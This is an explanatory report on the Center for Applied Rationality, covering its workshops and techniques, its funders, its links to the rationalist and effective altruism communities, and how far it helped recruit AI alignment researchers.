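# The Center for Applied Rationality's role in the rationalist and effective altruism communities

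## What CFAR is and what it ran

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit from Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for thinking and deciding at residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. Between 2012 and 2020 it had full-time instructors and a much wider reach than it has now. It is now small, and its *Mission* page lists about eight part-time curriculum developers, who work mostly remotely. In a December 2025 CFAR fundraising post, Salamon, now the executive director, wrote that CFAR had been "one of the major co-creators of the Bay Area rationalist community" and of the AI safety movement. People who worked there disagree somewhat about how far that is true and whether the two roles conflicted.

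### The communities around it

The rationalist community began on the internet. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong appeared between 2006 and 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well. The readers who gathered around them wanted to rid their own thinking of cognitive biases and, as New York magazine's *58 minutes with Julia Galef* (2021) puts it, to apply scientific thought and probabilistic reasoning to every sphere of life.

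Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that shares many members with the rationalist community. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some give money to global health charities. Others work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of those people work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

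CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until after its 2012 conference. It was driven by the worry that once machines can design AI better than people can, they could repeatedly improve themselves and quickly become far more intelligent than anything before them (president's letter, Singularity Institute *Strategic Plan*, 2011).

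### From minicamps to a nonprofit

Salamon started working on AI risk in 2008 and was on the Singularity Institute's staff when it began to teach rationality. By her rough count, the whole field then consisted of perhaps twenty people doing the equivalent of five full-time jobs. In CFAR's 2025 post, she recalls working very hard while feeling cut off from almost everyone else, because the risk did not register with them.

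The institute first tried a summer camp. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records a week-long "minicamp" from 28 May to 4 June 2011, which Salamon advertised as "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", and a longer Rationality Boot Camp that ran from mid-June into August. The institute paid for room, board and tuition at the minicamp. The plan was to hold eight three-hour sessions on rationality, five on social skills and three on existential risk. The institute reasoned that reducing the risk would take more clear-headed and effective people, some to do research and others to fund it or use their influence.

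Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012) reports an anonymous exit survey in which participants' median answer to "are you glad you came?" was 10 out of 10, and their median answer on whether life would go significantly differently was 7.5. The survey is weak evidence on the second question because participants answered before their lives had had time to change.

Three more minicamps followed in 2012, two lasting three days and one lasting eight, with about two dozen places at each. This time participants paid $650 for the short camps and $1,500 for the long one, though Salamon warned that these fees were still not enough to sustain the programme. Each day included five hours of core sessions, mostly exercises such as estimating unknown quantities from rough guesses or applying the rules of probability to everyday decisions. Participants could also book individual meetings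 about their careers and, if interested, about how to get involved in reducing existential risk. CFAR's four founders taught alongside Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser.

Sources differ on when CFAR began because it was incorporated before it started operating. Timelines Wiki dates the articles of incorporation to July 2011, under the name Feynman Foundation, and the change of name to July 2012. CFAR staff gave January 2012 as the starting date in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* at the end of 2019. By July 2012, a reader commenting on *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, a progress review of the Singularity Institute, had congratulated the institute on spinning off CFAR.

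In a later impact report, CFAR (2017) said it was founded to develop an art of rationality and train people in it, and to make some of those people more likely to work effectively on the world's most important problems. Salamon had a narrower personal motive. In CFAR's 2025 post, she says she took up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to provide a community in which people working on AI risk would feel less alienated from their surroundings. AI risk was therefore a reason for CFAR's existence from the beginning, even though most of what it taught had nothing to do with AI.

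CFAR's audience soon expanded beyond LessWrong. The 2012 minicamps worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. By the end of 2013, CFAR reported that guests who hadn't read them were also satisfied, including a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher.

### Inside a mainline workshop

"Mainline" is CFAR's word for its standard workshop, which is open to applicants from any field. About 25 guests arrive on a Wednesday evening and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. About a dozen people run the event (seven staff and five volunteers, by CFAR's count on the funding site Manifund). Some earlier workshops were bigger. Timelines Wiki cites a CFAR page, apparently from 2017, that put most workshops at around 32 participants and a few at up to 60.

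Nearly everyone lives in one large house, usually in shared rooms, and eats together. The first two days are full of small classes, where much of the work happens in pairs. An instructor explains a technique, then two guests try it on a real problem that one of them has brought. In one standard class, guests write a "bugs list" of things in their own lives that they would like to fix, which supplies problems for the exercises. In another, guests ask "Hamming questions" about their own lives. These are named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who liked to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them.

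The second half of the current workshop has fewer new classes and more practice at combining the techniques and using them in ordinary life. At the November 2025 workshop, for example, guests spent three and a half hours of the last day on an exercise called Questing. One person, the "hero", worked for about ten minutes on whatever they liked while a partner, the "sidekick", helped as directed, and then they swapped. According to CFAR, Questing got the best ratings of any activity in the exit survey.

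The workshop's length is deliberate. In CFAR's September 2025 announcement of new workshops, Salamon explains that people spend the first two days getting used to a set of strangers, which leaves two and a half days for unusually earnest conversation. Staff also designed the event to help guests make friends, with short talks by participants and flashcards for learning everyone's name and face. Salamon regards this as part of the teaching because she believes people will think in a certain way only when they have company willing to think that way with them.

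CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop during most of its first period. Salamon gives that price for all of 2012 to 2020, though it can't have applied to the 2012 minicamps, and estimates that $3,900 in 2012 was worth about $5,500 in 2025 dollars. Participants who decided after going home that the workshop had not been worth it could ask for a refund. The revived workshops cost between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, including room and board.

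### Four techniques

CFAR's curriculum ran to dozens of classes. Four of its ideas come up again and again in accounts by alumni.

Double crux is a way of handling disagreement. Each person looks for a "crux", a belief that would change their mind on the main question if it turned out to be false. If both positions depend on the same belief, that belief is the double crux, and they can investigate it instead of continuing the original argument. For example, two café owners might disagree about opening on Sundays. If both their views depend on how many people walk past on a Sunday, they can stop arguing and count them.

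A trigger-action plan, or TAP, ties a specific cue to a specific action, in the form "when X happens, I will do Y". Psychologists study these plans as "implementation intentions". Someone who keeps leaving their keys at home might plan, "When I touch the front door handle, I will feel for the keys in my pocket." The cue has to be concrete enough to notice. A resolution like "I'll try to be less forgetful" does very little because it has no cue.

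In goal factoring, a person lists the separate goals served by something they do or are thinking of doing, then asks whether something else would serve each goal better or more easily. CFAR's 2025 announcement applied this to the workshop it was advertising. It suggested that a reader who mainly wanted to support a rationality movement could start a local meetup, one who wanted a break and a chance to reflect could organise a camping trip with friends, and one who wanted to get better at achieving things could write regular reviews of their progress, perhaps with some coaching.

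The inner simulator is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that produces expectations without deliberate reasoning, such as the sense that a glass too near the edge of a table might fall. The technique is to consult it by imagining a specific situation. A student who plans to finish an essay by Friday, for example, imagines that it is Friday night and the essay isn't done, and notices whether this is surprising. If it isn't, the plan is likely to fail, and the student can start fixing it by addressing whatever they pictured going wrong.

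The evidence that these methods work comes mostly from CFAR's experience teaching them to participants. CFAR acknowledges that randomised trials have not verified most of its material and says it is willing to act on intuition as well as data.

### The other programmes

Mainline workshops were the core of the schedule, but CFAR ran or helped to run several other things for narrower groups.

Two of these were for secondary-school students. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) was first held in August 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley, as a free camp on mathematics and rationality. Timelines Wiki lists a session for every summer through 2019. Its counterpart was the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of effective altruist work, granted $304,000 for SPARC in 2016 and $340,000 for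 ESPR in 2017. CFAR announced in 2019 that ESPR would become a separate organisation under Jan Kulveit.

Other programmes were for people who might work on AI safety. CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) for prospective researchers. The first one began in July 2015 and lasted almost three weeks, and the 2017 edition was called AISFP. CFAR also held a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy and, in September 2016, a workshop meant to help machine learning researchers think more carefully about AI's effects. In February 2018 MIRI and CFAR began a joint series of short workshops, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). According to Timelines Wiki, there were seven more that year and many more in 2019. The workshops combined rationality classes with sessions on AI forecasting, where the technical problems might lie, and possible routes for research.

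These AI programmes were a small part of the calendar at least until 2017, when CFAR said about one in nine of its programmes focused on AI safety. AIRCS came after that count, so the share was probably higher by the end of the decade.

People who had already been to a workshop could join alumni workshops, a mailing list and reunions. CFAR (2013) listed an alumni reunion among its main goals for 2014, under the heading of community-building. Alumni also came back as volunteers, and some of them as teachers. In its retrospective on 2017, CFAR (2017) described training twelve alumni in an experimental instructor course and then giving them practice in a "sprint" of five introductory workshops between February and May.

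### Numbers and dates

CFAR had 894 alumni by June 2017, according to its impact report. In December 2025 it gave a larger figure of about 1,900, but this counts attendances at programmes of four and a half days or more, so someone who went to a mainline workshop, an alumni workshop and MSFP is counted three times. CFAR has not published the number of separate people. The total is plausible, since Salamon puts the number of retreats between 2012 and 2020 at about sixty, which would mean around thirty guests at each, or slightly fewer if the few workshops since then are included.

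CFAR (2025) sums up its own history as eight active years, from 2012 to 2020, and then quiet until the middle of 2025. That skips a set of workshops in 2022. The main dates are these:

- 2012: CFAR takes its present name, runs three minicamps and helps to launch SPARC.
- 2016: In December Salamon announces a new focus on AI safety. At the end of the year she succeeds Galef as president.
- 2020: The pandemic halts in-person events, and in June CFAR announces a sabbatical.
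- 2022: CFAR runs four workshops in the Czech Republic in the autumn, all of them free to participants.
- 2025: Two instructors try out material on a small group at Arbor Summer Camp. In November CFAR holds its first mainline workshop in three years, which CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) presents as the start of a pilot.
- 2026: A second pilot workshop takes place near Austin, Texas, in January. Donations fall short of the winter fundraising goal, but CFAR (2026) schedules another workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October.

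## The case that CFAR built the rationalist community and tied it to effective altruism

Salamon counts CFAR among the "major co-creators" of the rationalist community. The summary at the head of CFAR's 2025 fundraising posts makes the milder claim that CFAR played "a significant role" in forming it. The influence Salamon has in mind came mostly from what happened around the classes. In CFAR's main post from that series, she describes people coming to a workshop, getting pulled into "some sort of magic" there, and in some cases moving to the Bay Area or elsewhere to do new work.

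### From a workshop to a community

The process starts with friendship. Over the years, many guests told Salamon that a workshop was the first place they had managed to make friends since college, a decade or more earlier. For a while, at least, guests could also reconsider things they had taken for granted, such as their careers. Some went home with a possible new plan and people to discuss it with.

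Alumni events then connected people who had attended different workshops. In *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, CFAR (2017) gives the example of Eric Rogstad, who attended a workshop in June 2014, and Alexei Andreev, who had been to one of the 2011 camps. They met at the 2014 alumni reunion and later worked together as co-founders of Arbital, an online platform for discussing complicated topics.

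Some alumni moved, including Stephanie Zolayvar, a software engineer at Google in Seattle who gave part of her income to charity. She went to a workshop in September 2014, took a CFAR course for mentors and volunteered at several more workshops. There she got to know people who worked full-time on the problems she was donating to, and she began to think she could do the same. In mid-2015 she left Google and moved to the Bay Area to look for such work. She also wanted to live near the friends she had made.

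CFAR's ideas also reached people who never attended its workshops. Alumni taught double crux and other techniques to friends and colleagues, whom CFAR calls "grandstudents", a term coined by its former curriculum director Duncan Sabien. This secondhand spread is the hardest part of the process to measure, because someone who picks up a term from a friend may not know where it came from. Salamon says the effective altruist movement was taking in many newcomers at the time, and she hoped the workshops would help both communities absorb them without losing what made those communities good.

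### Reunions and the mailing list

CFAR's annual alumni reunion was an unconference, an event where attendees run the sessions. When Elizabeth, CFAR's community manager, announced the fifth reunion, CFAR planned to send guests an editable schedule so they could add their own classes and activities. About 175 tickets were available, and guests could pay what they could afford. One alumnus, about to borrow money for further study, asked what donation would cover the cost of attending. Elizabeth replied that CFAR did not want to cause its alumni financial pain and fully endorsed paying less.

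CFAR's interest in its alumni's social lives went beyond its own events. Timelines Wiki lists a 2017 competition, apparently run by CFAR, between rationalist group houses, the shared homes where many community members lived.

Salamon remembers the alumni community as very enjoyable and productive in the early years. It gradually became less committed and less trusting. She thinks this happened partly because time passed and partly because CFAR was not very good at running a community. The mailing list still has some interesting discussions, but she finds it less active and exciting than it was.

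She tentatively plans to start a new alumni community. Anyone who came to a workshop would be a member for a year or two, then lose their membership unless they volunteered, paid or made something for the other members. Earlier alumni would have to ask to join. The wider rationalist community has outlasted the decline of CFAR's alumni network, which suggests that by then it had other ways of keeping people in touch.

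### Citadel and the Future of Life Institute

Boston is the most detailed example of this process. The city had an active rationalist community by 2010, with monthly LessWrong meetups. Between 2011 and 2013, many of its members went to workshops and got to know people from the Bay Area. CFAR says the Boston group became much more active and better coordinated as a result.

In 2013 Jim Babcock and several other Boston rationalists moved into a group house they called Citadel, copying houses they had seen in California and New York. They practised rationality techniques there, hosted visitors and talked about the most important problems facing humanity.

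Victoria Krakovna was one of the first residents. She knew the rationalist community mostly from reading online until she attended a 2011 workshop run by the group that became CFAR. That autumn she moved to Boston for a PhD and joined some of the local rationalists she had met at the workshop. Conversations with them helped persuade her to take the risk from AI more seriously.

Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn went to a CFAR workshop in March 2013 and met the Boston rationalists that autumn. Krakovna first met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited Citadel. In March 2014 these four and Anthony Aguirre founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce existential risk, especially from AI. All the founders except Aguirre were CFAR alumni.

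Krakovna coordinated FLI's volunteers, and Citadel was a hub for their work. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people working on AI safety. The conference led Elon Musk to grant $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million.

Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". He pointed to the four CFAR alumni among FLI's founders and said seeing so many talented, idealistic people had given him confidence that FLI could succeed. Babcock guessed that without CFAR there would have been no Citadel in 2013, and that the Boston community would have been much less able to help.

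Krakovna guessed that without inspiration and support from the rationalist community, FLI probably would not have been founded in the form it took, and the 2015 conference might not have happened. She thought some of the founders would most likely have started another project on existential risk.

Krakovna was estimating the effect of the whole rationalist community, of which CFAR was one part. Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had already worked together on a conference in 2011, and by 2013 they wanted to do more about existential risk. So CFAR probably helped them find a fifth founder and a group of willing volunteers, but it did not bring most of the founders together. CFAR also chose this case as an example of success, so the case can't show how often workshops led to anything similar.

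### LessWrong and Lightcone

CFAR and LessWrong both grew out of the circle around Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong in 2009. He and his colleagues at MIRI stopped maintaining the site around 2012, according to Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a funding appeal by Oliver Habryka. By 2016 it was "basically dead", with about a quarter of its peak activity. CFAR was running several workshops a year while the community's main website declined, which is probably part of why people who were there remember CFAR as so central.

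Habryka, who had been at a CFAR workshop in 2015, rebuilt LessWrong in 2017 and recruited a team to run it. In 2021 the team reorganised as Lightcone Infrastructure, with LessWrong as one of several projects. Babcock, from the Boston house, also joined the LessWrong team. Adam Scholl, a former CFAR instructor, was among the few researchers with long-term support at Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus that Lightcone opened in a renovated hotel.

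CFAR was also legally linked to Lightcone as its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles employment for a project with no charitable status of its own. The LessWrong team kept its own management and made its own decisions. Habryka later set up a separate nonprofit to replace the arrangement, and some staff at first worked for it on contract from CFAR.

CFAR became involved through fiscal sponsorship in the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had given large sums to effective altruist causes before it collapsed in November 2022. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists a suit that FTX filed on 13 May 2024 to recover money from CFAR, Lightcone and a company called Lightcone Rose Garden. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, citing court filings, puts the transfers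 to CFAR in 2022 at $4.9 million, consisting of a $2 million grant in March and 14 further payments by October.

According to the same filings, FTX also lent $1 million for a deposit on the hotel, and the loan was never repaid. In a 2024 fundraising post for Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka says FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven, although it encouraged the team to expand aggressively. The two sides may be describing the deposit differently.

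The two sides settled. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from FTX and spent another 15% on legal fees, and Tallinn helped fund the settlement. Habryka treats the money as Lightcone's, so the payments to CFAR are poor evidence of how much FTX valued CFAR's own workshops.

Salamon thinks Lightcone Infrastructure has mostly taken over the work of spreading useful vocabulary and helping newcomers fit in, and has done it "spectacularly". Lightcone has more ways to reach people than CFAR had. It runs LessWrong and holds conferences and writing residencies at Lighthaven, and Habryka's team has helped people organise more than 5,000 meetups since 2017.

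### Guests from effective altruism

Effective altruists were a significant source of CFAR's workshop income between 2012 and 2020. Many had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good, and Salamon says they objected less to the $3,900 price because they saw it as an expense for the cause. CFAR also scheduled events around the movement's calendar. In August 2017 it held a lighter workshop just before EA Global, the movement's main conference series.

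Peter McIntyre, for example, became more involved in effective altruism through a CFAR workshop. He was a medical student in Australia, already very interested in the movement, when he attended the workshop in January 2015 and stayed on for a month as an intern. Some of the other guests were helping to organise EA Global, and through them he ended up running its Melbourne conference that year.

Conversations in Melbourne convinced McIntyre to take time off from medical school. Contacts he made through the conference led to three job offers, and he became director of coaching at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. He guessed that without CFAR he would probably have finished medical school, and would have attended EA Global but not helped to organise it. He might then have joined an effective altruist organisation about two years later.

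Stefan Schubert, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gave a similar account. He found the rationalist community online in late 2013 and attended a workshop the following June, where he met people who were very motivated to do good. He then went to EA Global 2014, which he thought he would otherwise have missed, and in 2016 he joined the Centre for Effective Altruism. He guessed that without CFAR he might have followed much the same path a year or two later, or might have taken a more traditional academic job. Both men were interested in these ideas before their workshops, so CFAR seems to have sped up their involvement more than it changed their views.

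### Open Philanthropy's grants

In 2016, Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, mainly because it believed CFAR's workshops introduced people to the effective altruist community or strengthened their ties with it. It also valued CFAR's interest in finding people to work on AI risk.

Open Philanthropy gave three examples of CFAR's apparent success: the founding of FLI, the recruitment of researchers for MIRI, and Wave, a company that reduces the cost of sending money abroad and whose founder considered CFAR influential in its success. The FLI example adds little to Tegmark's testimony, since Open Philanthropy based it on his comments and on conversations with CFAR.

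Open Philanthropy also judged CFAR's management and operations to be below the standard it normally expected of grantees, and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the possible exception of the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program. It made the grant partly to fix this. The budget set aside $360,000 a year for changes such as higher salaries, an executive assistant, someone to look after operations, and outside accountants. Another $100,000 was for workshop scholarships, and $120,000 was for a European summer programme for secondary-school students.

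Renewal of the grant depended partly on CFAR publishing measures of its impact, especially significant changes in its alumni's plans. CFAR published its case studies of McIntyre, Krakovna and others in January 2017, about six months after the grant. They gave the funder evidence of the kind of career change it wanted to see, which is another reason to read them cautiously.

When Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CFAR with $1,000,000 over two years, it wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". It said it would judge the new grant mainly on whether CFAR could provide adequate evidence that its programmes improved people's careers.

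In 2020 Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year of operations. In a short public explanation, it repeated its original reason for funding CFAR but did not say why it was ending its support. The three grants, which totalled $2.41 million, show that a well-informed funder found CFAR's role in effective altruism plausible enough to pay for, despite doubts about the organisation.

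### The community that came before

On a rival account, CFAR strengthened a community that blogs and meetups had already created. The dates support this. Salamon herself praises the "broad and deep engagement" of the people who commented on Overcoming Bias and went to meetups between 2007 and 2011. Boston's meetups were running before the first minicamp, and CFAR's first guests were already readers of the Sequences.

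Habryka also says that most people first encounter rationalist ideas by reading popular LessWrong posts, the blog Slate Star Codex or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. The few who become active contributors to LessWrong usually take another three or four years and spend a lot of time talking to others in person. CFAR's workshops fit into this second stage. Krakovna, for example, was already a reader, and the workshop introduced her to people in the city where she was about to live.

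In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who seemed to be doing good work in areas such as AI safety which organisations had helped them get involved or become more effective. It then weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be. The resulting estimates, which Habryka reproduced in Lightcone's 2024 fundraising post, allow a rough comparison between CFAR and other ways into this work. They put CFAR's spending at about $273 per point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $46 for the revived LessWrong. The summer programme SPARC did best at $9, though that figure leaves out the value of its volunteers' time.

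These numbers measure cost-effectiveness, so CFAR could have had a large influence and still scored badly because residential workshops are expensive. Eli Rose, who conducted the survey, also explained that it focused on people likely to have been influenced fairly recently, so it would have missed much of what CFAR did in its first few years, when its alumni community was liveliest.

In Boston, at least, CFAR made an existing group more ambitious and better connected, so "built" is too strong. "Co-creator" is more defensible, particularly for the Bay Area, but alumni found it hard to separate CFAR's influence from that of the people around it. Zolayvar credited CFAR's programmes with a third of her progress towards being able to do whatever work she thought important, and other parts of the Bay Area community with the rest.

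Ben Hoffman, a writer who had attended one of the 2011 camps and later moved to the Bay Area, gave up trying to separate CFAR's influence completely from the community's and spoke of the "CFARbundle". He attributed about 20% of the changes in his thinking directly to CFAR and another 40% to the wider rationalist community. CFAR had influenced that community and led him to spend more time with it, so by his estimate CFAR's share of the credit could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much of the community's influence one traces back to CFAR.

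## The claim that many alignment researchers came through CFAR

CFAR also claims to have supplied people to AI safety, especially to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. "Many alignment researchers came through CFAR" could mean that many researchers attended a workshop, that many attendees became researchers, or that CFAR caused them to become researchers. Checking the first requires only a list of researchers and a list of attendees. Checking the second also requires following up with the attendees who did something else. The third is the hardest to establish because it depends on what attendees would have done without CFAR, which even they can only guess.

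### Researchers who had been to a workshop

Most of MIRI's staff had attended a workshop by January 2017, according to CFAR's case studies. MIRI had only six research fellows then, so this is weak evidence about the wider field.

In a progress report, CFAR (2019) made a broader count, identifying 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 (58%) had attended "a workshop of some sort". CFAR thought workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of the 66 careers. It acknowledged that people outside these five organisations were doing similar work.

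MIRI probably accounts for much of the 58%, since it had about 20 research staff at the time and hired mostly through workshops it ran with CFAR. CFAR did not give separate figures for each organisation, but if all 20 had attended, only 18 of the other 46 researchers (39%) had.

Some people also attended after joining the field. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who was already working with MIRI, went to eight or ten AIRCS workshops. In a reply to the post *AIRCS Workshop*, he said he went partly to learn how to talk to other programmers about AI safety. A count of attendees would include him, although the workshops had not recruited him.

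The 2019 count is also a poor guide to the field today. CFAR ran very few workshops between early 2020 and late 2025, and AIRCS did not return after the pandemic, so few people who entered alignment research in those years can have come through CFAR. The claim now applies mostly to people who were in the field by 2019, whose share of it shrinks as others join.

### What became of 894 alumni

CFAR's most thorough attempt to follow up its guests was its 2017 impact study. CFAR surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and again in June 2017. It asked whether their involvement with CFAR had increased their positive impact on the world and, if so, what they were doing differently. Staff then read the answers and decided who had an "increase in expected impact" (IEI). A person had to meet three criteria:

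- Their current path was high-impact.
- It was substantially better than their old path.
- CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

CFAR could count a person's path as high-impact based on what it expected them to do later, as long as they were taking concrete steps towards it. Donors had to give at least $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give at least 5% of their income, and CFAR had to have made a difference of at least that size.

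By these criteria, 159 of the 894 alumni had an IEI, or about 18%. CFAR sorted them by their main type of work:

| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating to effective altruist organisations or causes | 32 |
| Preparing for a technical AI safety career, with no job or track record in it yet | 28 |
| Other effective altruist work, or preparing for it | 27 |
| Working with other EA or AI organisations, such as 80,000 Hours, DeepMind or OpenAI | 19 |
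| Leading or helping to run local groups and events | 17 |
| Working at or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or its summer programmes, ESPR and SPARC | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The 15 people at MIRI and the 28 preparing for technical careers add up to 43, about 5% of all alumni. Some of the 19 people at other organisations may also have been alignment researchers. CFAR left out researchers whose careers it had little effect on, so the total number of alumni who became researchers was probably somewhat higher. Even so, few alumni became researchers, as one would expect from workshops that mostly took people from any field.

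About half the alumni did not fill in the survey. Around a quarter of those who did were counted as having no IEI only because they gave too little information. The true number of IEIs could therefore be higher than 159, although people whose lives CFAR had changed were probably more likely to reply. CFAR's own staff judged the answers.

CFAR then compared the people with an IEI to the other respondents. Of those with an IEI, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of the others, and 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, also compared with 7%. People who were involved in the rationalist or effective altruist communities before they came were more likely to have an IEI than newcomers (32% compared with 14%). CFAR warned that these things may not have caused the increase, because someone very excited about rationality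 and effective altruism might go to more events, move to the Bay Area and do high-impact work in any case.

CFAR also rated the size of each increase from 0.1 to 10. On this scale, its AI programmes did about 3.3 times as well per participant as mainline workshops. That figure is the average of 3.7, when CFAR gave full credit to every programme a person had attended, and 2.9, when it gave all the credit to the person's first programme.

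Much of this advantage could come from selection, since the AI programmes took people who were likely to work on AI safety anyway. The ratings were also rough. CFAR thought impact varied by a factor of more than 100 and found it hard to say whether someone at the top of the scale should have a 10, an 80 or a 200.

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews, and it eventually profiled 22. It left out five whose paths CFAR did not seem to have affected much, and two who didn't reply or didn't want a profile. Staff asked the others what "counterfactual you" would be doing if they had never come across CFAR. They hoped this would make people less likely to credit CFAR out of politeness, because the natural positive answer is that one would have done something valuable anyway.

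Twelve of the 22 were on the list because of AI safety, nine for technical work and three for other work. All twelve knew about the topic before they went to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. CFAR may still have helped them decide to work on it or do the work better. For four of the nine who did technical work, the most influential part of CFAR was one of its AI programmes, even though these were only about a ninth of all programmes.

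CFAR judged that 13 of the 22 had increased their expected impact by at least about as much as an effective altruist organisation gains from a new hire. It acknowledged that this method would tend to miss people CFAR had drawn away from more valuable work.

### Whether MIRI's researchers would have joined anyway

CFAR kept the 22 profiles private, but its earlier case studies include several MIRI researchers' guesses about what they would have done without CFAR. Two of them gave probabilities.

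Patrick LaVictoire went to a CFAR workshop in 2012, when he was choosing between an academic career and a job as a data scientist. The workshop helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley and strengthened his connections with people around MIRI. He later attended MIRI's research workshops, co-wrote a paper and joined the staff in 2015. He guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect this guess to be very accurate.

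Jessica Taylor was already part of the Bay Area rationalist community and was planning to do machine learning research at Google when she attended a CFAR workshop in January 2015. She spent much of it thinking about her career, using goal factoring and talking to staff and other guests, and decided to work at MIRI. Taylor, who later wrote critically about both organisations, thought she would probably have joined MIRI eventually without CFAR, but put the chance that she would not have at between 10% and 50%.

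LaVictoire's estimate amounts to 0.3 of an extra recruit, the difference between 60% and 30%. Taylor's adds between 0.1 and 0.5. Together, these two people, who both attended and then joined MIRI, count as 0.4 to 0.8 of an extra recruit.

This sum arguably gives CFAR too little credit for LaVictoire, because his figures are his chances of joining MIRI before he decided, while Taylor's figure takes it as given that she joined. If six out of ten people in LaVictoire's position joined MIRI with CFAR, and three of those six would have joined anyway, then half of those who joined did so because of CFAR. If LaVictoire therefore counts as 0.5, the total is between 0.6 and 1.0.

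If the 15 careers in CFAR's 2019 count were like these two, they would amount to about three to eight extra researchers. That estimate is very weak because it rests on two people's guesses, but it shows that a count of alumni can be much higher than a count of extra researchers.

CFAR mostly affected when Scott Garrabrant joined MIRI. He had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a mathematics student when he attended the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program. He had a year of his PhD left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc. After the programme he committed to MIRI, finished the PhD in five months and started work there in December 2015. He thought that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc. Garrabrant went on to lead MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements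 before anyone has proved or disproved them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, considered logical induction MIRI's most important result in five years.

CFAR may have had its largest effect on MIRI through Benya Fallenstein, who gave no probability. She had done research with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she felt unable to leave her PhD. While talking to a CFAR staff member shortly after a July 2013 workshop, she worked out why leaving felt so bad and realised she could fix the problems. She became MIRI's first major research hire after it decided to focus on technical work. Soares says MIRI brought him on in 2014 because Fallenstein asked about him, and he thinks he would otherwise have taken at least a couple more years to get involved.

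It also matters whether MIRI could have hired someone else. Soares thought that if MIRI had lost one of its researchers between 2013 and 2016, it would most likely have had a smaller team, so an extra recruit was a gain for MIRI. The gain for AI safety as a whole could be smaller, because Taylor, for example, had hoped that her work at Google would have some effect on AI safety.

CFAR could also help people who would have joined anyway. Soares estimated that 5–10% of MIRI's research output was due to personal effectiveness its staff had gained from CFAR. He said that double crux, for example, helped researchers work together. Taylor thought CFAR and its alumni network had made her 15–20% more productive.

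### How MSFP and AIRCS recruited

MIRI funded the first summer fellows programme in 2015. By 2019 applicants had interviews, and those accepted got free food and lodging at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, according to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019). That year 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers came for 14 days. CFAR's *August Newsletter* describes them attempting research, practising double crux and writing blog posts about their ideas.

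AIRCS was shorter and aimed more at programmers, with about half of its material on alignment. MIRI paid everyone's expenses. In a fundraising post, it said that its hires and job trials "typically" came from these workshops (MIRI, 2019). By the end of 2019, CFAR was spending about a third of its staff time on AIRCS. AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output over the previous two years, a far larger share than in 2017.

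By then, CFAR said, 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. It thought the workshops had played a non-trivial part in nine of these cases. MIRI had hired six graduates, and others had gone to organisations including OpenAI. Three of the 12 had already left their positions and were no longer working as alignment researchers. About 16 workshops had been held with roughly 15 participants each, so about one place in twenty had led to a job or internship. CFAR expected more to follow, because earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to have an effect.

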